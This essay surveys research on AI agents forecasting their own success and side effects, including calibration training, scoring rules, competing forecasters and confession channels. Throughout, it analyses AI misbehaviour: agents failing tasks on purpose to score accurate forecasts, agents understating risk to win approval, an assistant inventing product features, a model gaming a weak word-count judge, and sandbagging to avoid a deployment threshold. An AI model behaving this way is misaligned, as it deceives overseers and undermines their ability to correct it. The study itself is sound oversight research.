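Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, directly trained an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B to forecast its own success. With every action, the agent stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. The main experiment used the household tasks of ALFWorld. In each of 120 training rounds, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. Each step earned credit for the final result of the attempt, 1 or 0, and for how well its stated confidence matched that result. Hathidara tried four versions of the accuracy reward, each combining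 the Brier score with a small term that affected the spread of the stated confidences. A control agent earned rewards for success and for writing its confidence in the right format, but not for accuracy.

| | Untrained | Format-only control | Four versions with accuracy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
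| Brier penalty, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Success rate at the most confident 10% of early steps | 49.3% | 46.5% | 56.1–65.7% |

Much of the large fall in calibration error came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Failed attempts run longer, so only 5.7 per cent of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, yet its average confidence was 47.5 per cent. Training brought that average down to between 8.2 and 16.3 per cent. An agent that stated 5.7 per cent at every step would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier penalty of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054, about as good as the trained agents'.

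AUROC is better evidence, because a constant forecast scores 0.5. It rose in all four versions, by 0.048 to 0.101 in the first three steps. Hathidara compared two of the versions directly with the control. They beat it by 0.053 and 0.082, so practice in writing down a number does not explain the gain.

The agent's forecasts could have improved because it recognised difficult tasks or because it noticed when a particular attempt was going badly. To separate these explanations, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the first three steps, the untrained agent's AUROC on this comparison was 0.606, and the trained agents' ranged from 0.585 to 0.661. No trained agent met the criterion for improvement that Hathidara had set in advance. Only 15 to 20 tasks in each condition had both successes and failures, so the comparison could have missed a modest gain.

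The clearest change came at the first step, before the game had responded to any action. AUROC there rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. When Hathidara had the untrained agent always choose its most likely output, its first confidence was exactly 50 per cent on all 64 tasks in a sample. The trained agents had learned to recognise tasks that they would probably fail. This makes sense given the training, because when all six attempts at a task fail, lower confidence earns more reward at every step, including the first.

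An overseer could use these forecasts to decide which tasks to hand to the agent, but not which of two attempts at the same task to stop. However, when Hathidara kept only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the success rate was about 36 per cent with or without training. The untrained agent could already sort whole tasks fairly well once it had seen the game's first responses, so the main benefit of training was getting this information earlier.

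Other tests gave mixed results. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, success rose from 14.6 to 26.2 per cent, and AUROC within tasks rose by 0.265 at the first step. The AUROC gain faded later in the attempt, and the control could not show whether the accuracy reward had caused it. On WebShop's shopping tasks, the agent succeeded in only 0.9 per cent of attempts before training and 1.6 per cent after, too few to judge its forecasts. A model with twice as many parameters improved slightly on ALFWorld, from 0.697 to 0.729, but the difference could be chance. Each version was trained only once.

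Hathidara also trained agents on recorded attempts, which they could not influence. AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in the three environments. However, a simple formula using only the step number and output length reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, beating the trained agents in two of the three. After Hathidara removed what this formula could explain, the trained agents' AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained agents' was near 0.5. On WebShop, six scoring rules, including the improper absolute-error rule, gave similar results, but AUROC cannot detect the exaggerated forecasts that the absolute-error rule rewards.

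In ALFWorld the accuracy reward did not reduce task success, but 120 rounds of training may have been too few to teach the agent to fail on purpose. They may not even have been enough to teach it to succeed more often, since the control agent, whose rewards included task success but not accuracy, did not improve at the tasks either.

### How much weight a forecast can bear (author's own derivation)

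The author's own calculation below asks when an accuracy reward would give an agent a reason to fail. It leaves out Hathidara's small terms for format and spread, and assumes one forecast per attempt. Let Y be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, let c be the stated confidence, and let w be the weight on accuracy. The reward is

Y + w(1 − (c − Y)²).

If the agent succeeds with probability p and honestly states c = p, its expected reward is

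p + w(1 − p(1 − p)).

The slope of this expression is 1 − w + 2wp. Its minimum is 1 − w, at p = 0, so the expected reward rises with the chance of success at every value of p only if w is at most 1. If w is greater than 1, an agent that is unlikely to succeed can raise its expected reward by making failure more certain.

| Chance of success | Expected reward, w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
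| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 1.04 | 2.72 |
| 1/3 | 0.72 | 1.11 | 2.67 |
| 2/3 | 1.06 | 1.44 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

At w = 3, certain failure earns 3, which is more than the agent can expect from attempting a task with a chance of success below two thirds. For any weight above 1, the break-even chance of success is 1 − 1/w. The agent can guarantee failure by stopping. With a weight of 3, an agent like Hathidara's, which succeeds in a fifth of its attempts, would do best to abandon most tasks at once and state a confidence of zero, and its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

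The same limit follows from Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory. Because Y is always 0 or 1, the reward can be rewritten as

w + (1 − w + 2wc) × Y − wc².

The bracket is the number of shares the agent holds in its own success, and wc² is their price. At w = 1, the agent buys 2c shares for c², which is the share-selling rule given earlier, doubled and with a constant added. At w = 3, an agent that states a confidence below one third holds a negative number of shares, so it earns more reward by failing than by succeeding. Hathidara's main accuracy reward had a weight of exactly 1, the largest weight at which the number of shares is never negative. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) reports a related theorem that adding a suitably scaled accuracy score to a payment for results can make the combined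 rule strictly proper.

A weight of 1 still gives the agent little reason to improve at the tasks where it does worst. The expected reward is then 1 + p², so raising p, the chance of success, from 0 to 20 per cent adds 0.04, compared with 0.20 under the task reward alone. Raising it from 80 to 100 per cent adds 0.36. With a weight of 0.5, each improvement adds at least half of what it would under the task reward alone.

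Developers who add up accuracy scores over many steps can exceed the limit by accident. For example, thirty forecasts weighted at 0.1 each have a combined weight of 3. Hathidara avoided this by crediting each step with the full result of the attempt but only that step's own accuracy score.

The limit on w also applies only when the agent forecasts the outcome that earns the task reward. In the example with two equally fast edits, the forecast was about backups but the task reward was for speed, so no positive weight was safe.

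### Paying one copy for results and another for accuracy

A developer could have one copy of the model choose the edit and earn the task reward, while another forecasts the edit's effects and earns a Brier score. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a similar case, in which one expert's recommendation is final and a second expert forecasts what it will lead to. The second expert has no influence on the action, so it cannot favour actions whose effects are easy to predict, and its reward can depend on the probability it gives to any outcome, including a missing backup. The two experts don't have to agree about the likely effects.

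But an overseer usually wants a forecast in order to decide whether to allow the action, which gives the forecaster influence again. Suppose a reviewer refuses any edit with more than a 10 per cent chance of stopping the backups, and the true chance is 30 per cent. If the forecaster says 30 per cent, the reviewer refuses the edit, nobody learns what it would have done, and the forecaster gets no reward. If it says 10 per cent, the reviewer approves the edit and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.75, so it understates the risk. The developer could instead penalise the forecaster for its errors, with no penalty when the reviewer refuses. Even an honest forecast would then have an expected penalty of 0.21 if the reviewer approved the edit, so the forecaster would do better to get the edit refused, overstating the risk if necessary.

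In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved a general version of this problem. If a decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single forecaster's honest answers reliably lead to the best action. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues got around this by having the decision-maker take every action with at least some small probability and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. For example, if the reviewer randomly approves one in a hundred of the edits that would otherwise be refused, and multiplies the score for those by 100, the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the decision.

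Hudson objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible action when a random number selects it, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. A developer can avoid the first problem by trying the refused edits on a copy of the server, provided the copy responds as the real one would and the effects appear soon enough to score.

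A forecaster may also have its own stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, where the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier adds a payment that exactly offsets the forecaster's stake, leaving an ordinary proper score. The mayor has to know how large the stake is, although Boutilier also derives limits on the damage when the mayor knows it only roughly. A copy of a coding agent may have a similar stake, because earlier training may have rewarded the model for getting edits approved. Its developer knows what the training rewarded, but not how strongly the model now favours approval.

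### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even a forecaster with no stake in a decision can affect the outcome if people read its forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies such forecasts, which researchers call performative. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper gives a formula for the chance of a run after each possible forecast. The table applies the formula and the Brier score to several forecasts.

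| Forecast of a bank run | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.922 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

Three of these forecasts, 10, 60 and 90 per cent, are fixed points, meaning that they are still correct after people have read them. The Brier score gives the same reward for 10 and 90, though the bank is probably safe after the first forecast and probably ruined by the second. The forecast with the highest score is 100 per cent, which isn't a fixed point because it slightly overstates the danger, but the forecast itself causes almost all of that danger.

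Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only accurate forecast does not get the highest score. Such cases are normal. If the forecast's influence varies smoothly and in no special pattern, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both accurate and highest-scoring. In their simulations, the errors were often larger than 5 to 10 percentage points. For events with two outcomes, they show how to design scoring rules whose highest-scoring forecast is as close as one likes to an accurate forecast, provided the forecast's influence is limited. This is impossible for events with more than two outcomes.

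*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple formula for the best forecast when the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose the probability would be 70 per cent without a forecast and moves a quarter of the way towards whatever is forecast. The best forecast under the Brier score is then 80 per cent. Chan suggests audits that penalise any misreport they find, with larger errors more likely to be found. As the penalty rises, the best forecast approaches the original probability, and it matches that probability if a flat payment replaces the score. As Chan admits, it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm in this way, and the method assumes that the auditor can recognise a wrong forecast.

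Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. In a hospital example that Hudson describes, patients get extra care if their forecast chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One kind of patient dies in 90 per cent of cases without extra care and in 20 per cent with it. If the forecast is 90 per cent, these patients get extra care and only 20 per cent die, but if it is 20 per cent, they get none and 90 per cent die. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, the highest that does not trigger extra care, so rewarding accuracy leads to the higher death rate.

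The hospital could instead ask for a separate forecast for each course of action, and the honest answers would be 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast always exists if it is conditional on everything through which the forecast affects the outcome, but they also prove that ordinary scoring rules don't reliably reward it. An honest forecast scores 0.91 on average if there is no extra care and 0.84 if there is, because a 90 per cent chance is closer to certainty than a 20 per cent chance. The forecaster therefore scores higher by falsely claiming that extra care would be more dangerous than none. The hospital then withholds the care and never finds out that the claim was false.

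### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes to remove this incentive by having two forecasters compete. Each gives a forecast for every possible action. The overseer takes the action that looks best, and each forecaster's score is its own accuracy on that action minus the other's, so the scores always add up to zero. An action that is easy to predict is equally easy for both, so neither gains by steering the overseer towards it.

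When the forecasters disagree, the overseer in the main version believes whichever forecast is more favourable to the action. Suppose both forecasters know the truth but one exaggerates the danger of the best edit. The other can state the truth, which gets the edit approved and wins the point. If one forecaster hides the danger of a bad edit and the overseer approves it, the other wins if its own forecast was accurate. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own answers, the overseer takes the action it would most prefer if it knew the truth. Honest forecasts by both are always an equilibrium. Forecasts for rejected actions may still be wrong, but neither forecaster gains by lying about them.

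Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those with this zero-sum form can achieve such results. An ordinary accuracy reward is therefore unlikely to produce such honest forecasts by accident.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the forecasting model increase its reward by influencing which action was chosen. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the actions that the simulated decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving sooner, and at a lower level, than they did with competition. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved, and so did the decision-maker's results. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

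The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probability of every outcome. Suppose one copy of the coding agent has opened the script behind job 14 and knows that the edit will stop the backups, while the other has seen only a job number and puts the chance of that at 10 per cent. An overseer who follows the rule believes the more favourable forecast and approves the edit, despite the correct warning. The informed copy scores 1 and the other 0.19, so the informed copy gains 0.81 when the backups stop.

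Hudson shows that with two forecasters, the overseer can average the forecasts instead, if the overseer's preferences satisfy a standard condition. The average here is 55 per cent, so an overseer who refuses anything above 50 would reject the edit. But if the informed copy stated 80 per cent instead of 100, the average would fall to 45, the overseer would approve the edit, and the informed copy would gain 0.77 instead of nothing. The informed copy therefore has a reason to state a lower probability than it believes until the other copy learns to open the script too, which might happen over many rounds of training.

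Rewarding the agent for results avoids this competition, but Hudson objects that it requires the overseer to specify a utility function, and people find it hard to write down everything they value. One reply is that the overseer need only judge the one outcome that occurs, whereas choosing between forecasts requires comparing many possible outcomes that may never happen. Which is easier depends on the case. An overseer can easily see that losing a database is bad, but it can't reward an agent for avoiding the loss until the loss would have become apparent.

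### Two copies with the same weights

In practice, an actor and a forecaster would often be two sessions of one model, or two parts of a single output, and would share all their weights. In one of Hudson's experiments, a model competed against an exact copy of itself. Both copies always gave the same forecast, so every score was zero. The model could still learn because the training algorithm adjusted one copy's forecast while treating the other's as fixed. Hudson notes that the resulting adjustments were nearly identical to those from training in which the forecast could not influence the choice. An exact copy satisfies the assumption of shared beliefs, but it only keeps the model from earning credit for its influence and cannot correct the model's mistakes.

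Hudson removed learned manipulation faster and more completely by randomly switching off different parts of the network for each forecast, so that the two copies disagreed slightly. These small random disagreements are a much milder test than a case in which one copy has read a crucial file and the other has not.

A developer can separate the credit that an actor and a forecaster receive even if they share weights. Hathidara's agent wrote its action and its confidence together, and both earned credit for the sum of success and accuracy. A developer could instead credit the action only for success and the stated confidence only for accuracy. Training would then never reinforce an action for being easy to predict, and the limit on the weight w would no longer matter. Credit is harder to divide when an agent reasons at length before answering, because the same reasoning can lead to both the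 action and the forecast. If the agent decided to stop so that it could forecast its failure exactly, the reasoning behind that decision would earn credit for accuracy.

Separate credit does not fully separate the two roles, either, because training the forecasts still changes the shared network. Hudson lists several ways a model could come to influence what it predicts even if training never directly rewarded that influence. It might learn to search for whatever raises its score, or carry habits from historical data into situations where its forecasts have effects. Developers could also select for such influence unintentionally. Suppose they train ten versions of the coding agent with separate credit and release the one with the best combined score for page speed and forecast accuracy. If the versions score equally on page speed, one that removes the backup job will forecast backups more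 accurately, and the developers will release it.

Developers could avoid some of these effects by copying the agent's network and training the copy only to forecast. The copy would start with what the agent knew at that point, and its training would not change the agent. But the copy would still need the agent's record and new training data whenever the agent's behaviour changed.

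## How training the policy distorts its forecasts

Most agents get no reward for accurate forecasts. Training still changes their forecasts, because the network that produces them is trained to do other things, such as win approval, choose good actions or answer questions correctly. An agent can do all of these well while being wrong about side effects, and being wrong sometimes helps it do them.

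### Approval rewards reassuring forecasts

Suppose the coding agent's reward depends on whether a reviewer approves its edit, and the reviewer reads the agent's effect forecast before deciding. Approval is worth 1 and rejection 0. The edit has a 10 per cent chance of losing data, and the reviewer would reject it if the agent said so. If the agent states a negligible risk instead, the reviewer approves. The company later traces 5 per cent of data losses back to the edits that caused them, and the developer deducts a penalty P for each one it traces. An understated forecast then earns, on average,

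1 − 0.10 × 0.05 × P = 1 − 0.005P.

An honest forecast earns a reward of 0, so the agent gains by understating the risk unless the penalty exceeds 200 times the value of approval. If the true chance of loss were 1 per cent and the reviewer still rejected honest forecasts, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000.

The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. During training it will word its forecasts in various ways, and the reassuring wordings will earn more reward and become more frequent. On average, only one in 200 understated forecasts is penalised, so a run with 100 of them has a 61 per cent chance of no penalty. The reward data would then contain no sign that the wording was a mistake, however large the penalty.

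A smaller penalty is enough to keep the agent's forecasts honest when it has a good alternative. If the agent could instead compress the site's images, truthfully forecast no risk, and earn 0.8 for a slightly smaller gain in speed, the penalty would need to exceed only 40. The pressure to understate risk is therefore strongest on tasks where every available action carries some risk.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found this kind of distortion in shopping assistants. In *RLHS*, they trained small language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. A larger model played the customer. The assistant could see a table of three products and their features, but the customer had to ask about them. When customers rated the conversation as soon as it ended, their satisfaction rose throughout training while the value of their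 purchases fell. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though none of the three did. The assistant's table had the correct information, so ignorance doesn't explain the false claim.

To fix this, Liang and colleagues had the customer rate the assistant only after seeing a language model's simulation of the purchase and its result. The simulation did not depend on what the assistant had told the customer, so the assistant could not improve its rating by making the outcome sound better. The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 human participants.

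| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The participants could not tell the two assistants apart until they learned what they had bought. Similarly, a reviewer who judges a coding agent by how its forecasts sound cannot tell good forecasts from bad ones until the results are known.

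The method penalises only harms that appear in the simulation. Liang and colleagues correctly argue that errors in the simulator do not give the assistant a reason to lie, but an error can remove its reason to warn. If the simulator does not represent job 14 as the backup, it will produce a future with faster pages and no data loss, and the rater will reward an agent that never mentioned backups. Simulating six months, including a disk failure, would be much harder than simulating the arrival of a television. Liang and colleagues note that a simple query may not capture the effects of long processes with several stages.

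### How large penalties go wrong

A developer could try to set the penalty high enough to deter forbidden actions. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposed a general rule that the developer find any method that detects forbidden actions with some probability above zero, and make the penalty inversely proportional to that probability. He traces the principle to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. In Saunders's example, an agent writes an essay from a library that the overseer has no time to read, so the overseer checks the essay against a random set of books. If the agent copied from a book and the chance of drawing that book is one in 1,000, the penalty has to be about 1,000 times what the copied essay would have earned.

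Saunders extended the rule to concealment. The overseer could forbid any action that would look worse if someone explained it properly. A milder version lets the agent attach a report and penalises it only if some other explanation would make the action look worse than the report did. The coding agent could then remove the backup job without a penalty as long as it reported the removal. Saunders suggests finding possible explanations by sampling random parts of the agent's memory from the run. He also considers random strings of text, but warns that some strings might convince the overseer that harmless actions are forbidden.

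The proposal assumes that the agent knows the rule and can predict its consequences. An agent that learns only from rewards may never receive the penalty, as in the run of 100 forecasts. When it does receive one, the penalty far outweighs its other rewards. With a penalty of 200 and a 0.5 per cent chance of receiving it, the standard deviation of the reward for an understated forecast is about 14, compared with a reward of 1 for approval. The training algorithm therefore needs a great many attempts to determine whether understating increases the average reward.

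Large penalties also fall on honest agents. Suppose that the true risk of another edit is 1 per cent, the agent reports this, and the reviewer approves the edit. If a loss occurs, nobody can tell from that one case whether the agent honestly estimated the risk at 1 per cent or knew it was 10 per cent. If the developer penalises every traced loss that followed a low forecast, a penalty of 200 reduces this agent's average reward by 0.1, and a penalty of 2,000 reduces it by 1, which cancels the whole reward for approval. The agent would learn to avoid useful edits with small risks.

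Saunders describes the same problem in the library example. An agent that is unsure whether its essay resembles some book it has not read will avoid Shakespeare and write about an obscure blog post, because fewer books could expose it. It will also prefer violations that are harder to detect. If the overseer knew the probability of detecting each violation, dividing the penalty by it would solve both problems, because the expected penalty would then depend only on the chance that the action was forbidden. Saunders concedes that this probability is hard to obtain. A cautious underestimate would still deter known violations but would remove only part of the excess caution. The difficulty is worse for side effects, because the ones that are hardest to detect are usually those nobody has an estimate for.

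### The best-rated action is usually overrated

An agent can be too optimistic about its own choices even if it never tries to please anyone. Suppose it compares ten equally good actions, and its estimate of each one is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, which usually has a large positive error. On average, it overrates that action by about 1.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 if it chooses between two actions. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

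Suppose the coding agent is choosing among ten possible edits, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, and its estimates are typically wrong by 10 percentage points. It will submit the edit it rates highest, with a forecast of about 75 per cent. The ten forecasts average about 60 per cent, but the reviewer sees only the one for the submitted edit.

Overestimation also occurs when the actions aren't equally good. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, the highest of ten estimates is on average 2.18 standard deviations above the mean, while the true value of that action is only 1.09 above it. Choosing the best-rated action is still right, but an overseer should expect half the advantage that the agent forecasts. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking each estimate towards the average before comparing them, which requires knowing how large the errors are.

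Selection biases the agent's forecasts of whatever it selects for. If it also screens its edits and submits the one with the lowest predicted risk, it will understate that risk. For example, if ten edits each had a true risk of 5 per cent and the forecasts had typical errors of 2 percentage points, the lowest forecast would be about 1.9 per cent. If the agent ignores the risk to backups when choosing an edit, selection alone does not bias its forecast of that risk, although the forecast may be poor for other reasons.

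The same bias affects agents trained by Q-learning. Each update uses the highest estimate for the next state, so an overestimate there passes into the estimate for the current state, and from there to earlier ones. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz analysed the effect in 1993. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that it does not depend on where the errors come from. If m actions are equally good and the errors cancel out across them, with an average squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least

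√( C / (m − 1) ).

For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is one third. Typical errors are much larger, as the figure of 1.54 shows.

They then measured the effect in DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games with a deep network. The games have no randomness and the network was flexible, which should both help the program make accurate estimates. Its estimates of its future score were still consistently too high in the six games they plotted, sometimes vastly so. In two games with extreme overestimates, the program's actual scores fell when the overestimation began.

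Van Hasselt and colleagues also point out that overestimates do not affect the agent's choices if they are the same for every action. They would still mislead an overseer who approves any action with a forecast above some threshold. The belief maps that Yau and colleagues proposed would not expose the error, because multiplying an action's map by the rewards always gives the agent's value estimate. If that estimate is too high, the map shows too many rewarding events.

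The fix was to choose an action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with another. In Double DQN, the current network selects the action and an older copy of it supplies the value. An action that the current network overestimates by chance will not necessarily be overestimated by the older copy. Estimates came much closer to the true scores, and the program played better. But *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the fix as partial, because the older copy is not independent of the current network. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) notes that the original Double Q-learning, which uses two separate sets of estimates, tends to underestimate slightly instead.

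An overseer can apply the same idea by getting the forecast for the chosen edit from another copy of the agent that did not help choose it. This removes the bias only to the extent that the copies make different errors. If the two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second copy overrates the chosen edit by 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23, which is most of the original bias. Copies that have the same weights and read the same files probably share many errors.

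### Effects that earn no reward

Some agents plan with an internal model of their environment. Whether that model can also forecast the effects of the agent's actions depends on how the developer trained it. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games without access to the rules, plans by simulating moves in a network trained for that purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the training loss uses three quantities: the reward, the value of the position and the choice of move. The loss does not compare the simulated next state with the real one.

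The theory behind this is value equivalence. Take a set of policies and a set of value functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. Two models of an environment are value-equivalent for these sets if, for each policy and value function, they give the same result for

expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state.

An agent that uses only those policies and values can plan equally well with either model, even if the two predict different states, as long as their numbers agree.

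Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for fast pages and 0 for slow ones, and removing job 14 makes pages fast nine times out of ten but always stops the backups. An accurate model gives the removal a value of 0.9. So does a model that predicts the same chance of fast pages but wrongly predicts that backups will continue. A model that predicts with certainty an intermediate state worth 0.9, which never occurs on a real server, also gives the same value. Training on value alone doesn't favor the accurate model over the other two. An agent with a limited network may even do better with a model that ignores backups, because this leaves more capacity for details that affect speed.

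Adding a value function that counts backups to the set would rule out the model in which backups continue. If the set contained every possible value function, only a model with the true probabilities would remain. Richens and colleagues reached a similar result, that an agent competent at a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. An agent with one narrow goal need not have learned this.

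*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's learned model was inaccurate at evaluating policies that differed from those seen in training, which limited how much MuZero could improve by planning. MuZero still performs well because its search favours moves to which its policy already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those. An overseer who asks what would happen if the agent left job 14 alone may be asking about an action to which the policy gives low probability, where the model is least reliable. So the agent's good performance is weak evidence that the model's forecasts are accurate for the comparison the overseer needs.

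This argument is strongest for agents that learn everything from reward. A language model has already learned to predict a lot of text, including text about backups, before reinforcement learning begins. In experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, reinforcement learning on terminal tasks barely changed how well the model predicted terminal output, so at least at that scale it did not erase what the model knew. Training may do more damage to how the model expresses that knowledge.

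### Calibration after post-training

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict text, and post-training, which includes RLHF, then turns it into an assistant or agent. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training but much less so after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that post-training generally worsens calibration, even when accuracy improves.

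A small example shows how both can happen. Imagine a group of questions that look alike to the model, with two possible answers. Answer A is right 60 per cent of the time. Let q be the probability with which the model gives A. Pre-training minimises −log of the probability given to the correct answer, and this loss is lowest at q = 0.6, so the model's probabilities match the facts. Reinforcement learning for correct answers maximises

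0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. The model's accuracy rises from 52 to 60 per cent, and the probability it gives to A rises from 60 to 100. It has become more useful and lost its record of how uncertain it was.

The example is about how likely a model is to produce an answer, and a model could still state "60 per cent" in words. But post-training often doesn't reward it for doing so. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites work pointing out that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores better on average. RLHF can also make a model shift its confidence towards what the user already believes. A reviewer who asks "this is safe, isn't it?" may therefore get a lower estimate of the risk than one who asks neutrally.

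Results from 2026 fit the older pattern. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested models on mathematical reasoning and found calibration errors above 0.3 in every starting model. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then raised the models' confidence and worsened their overconfidence. Training for correctness and calibration together did not solve the problem without noticeably reducing performance.

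*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on the same data, starting from Qwen3-4B, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning improved accuracy, which shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the model was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good example answers, restored well-calibrated confidence. This fits the two-answer example, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pre-training. The damage was repaired in a small model, on question-answering tasks with checkable answers.

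Another cause is that models are overconfident in their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this as a basic mechanism of poor calibration after post-training. Related work found that a model is significantly more confident in an answer that appears as its own output than in the same answer supplied by the user. An overseer could try to reduce this overconfidence by giving the agent's edit to a fresh copy of the model as if a colleague had written it. This may help only a little with coding agents, because GPT and Gemini were also overconfident about each other's changes in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment.

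### A separate channel for honest reports

If approval distorts what an agent reports, a developer can stop the report from affecting approval. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the best-known attempt. After the model has given its answer, a system message asks for a confession, which has three parts:

- a list of the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones
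- an analysis of whether it met each of them
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

A separate model scores the confession for honesty. That score is used only to train the confession, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer. So a model that cheated on a test can keep the reward for passing and get another for admitting that it cheated.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating and breaking instructions. On average across the tests, the model misbehaved without confessing 4.4 per cent of the time. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be larger. If the model had misbehaved in 20 per cent of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22 per cent of those cases. Most of the missed confessions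 happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its own mistake.

One experiment tested whether the model would learn to cheat on its confessions as well as on the task. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was a weaker model that counted words badly. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words, and the judge often accepted it. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all its failures.

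*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the chances of success. If a real solution to a difficult task has a 10 per cent chance of passing and a trick has a 50 per cent chance, reinforcement learning favours the trick. In the confession, a false denial might also get past the judge half the time. But a true confession is easy to prove, because the model can point to the sentence with the wrong count. If the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time, they earn more reward on average than false denials.

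The argument depends on how often the judge would accept a denial. For a miscounted sentence, that was perhaps half the time. For a side effect that surfaces months later, the judge might accept "no side effects" 99 per cent of the time. A true account of how an edit to a schedule will lead to data loss could be long and hard to verify, and if the judge accepted it only 95 per cent of the time, the denial would earn more reward on average. This is the same problem as in the approval case, with a different judge. At worst, training would produce a human simulator, a system that reports what a person looking at the evidence would believe.

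Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, using a newer version of the method. Training changed little where the model had behaved well, but where it had misbehaved, the trained model more often stated that it had failed a specific goal and less often that it was unsure. Confessions got worse on one test for deliberate underperformance, in which the model was told that a score above 50 per cent would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent failures, which Barak and colleagues regard as borderline, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid the threshold. An overseer would learn what the model did but not why, and the reason matters more for predicting what it will do next.

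OpenAI's researchers also found that a monitor often did worse with the confession than with the model's private reasoning, partly because some of the tests measured the influence of a hint rather than wrongdoing. They expect the fixed format to miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. They describe the work as a proof of concept, with limited computation and data.

Two other projects from 2026 help to separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the training. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) used a prompt alone to have a model fill in a separate record alongside its answer, in a scenario about hiding an unfinished tool call. The record mirrored the answer, so a separate place to be honest did not help when the model had no separate reward for using it.

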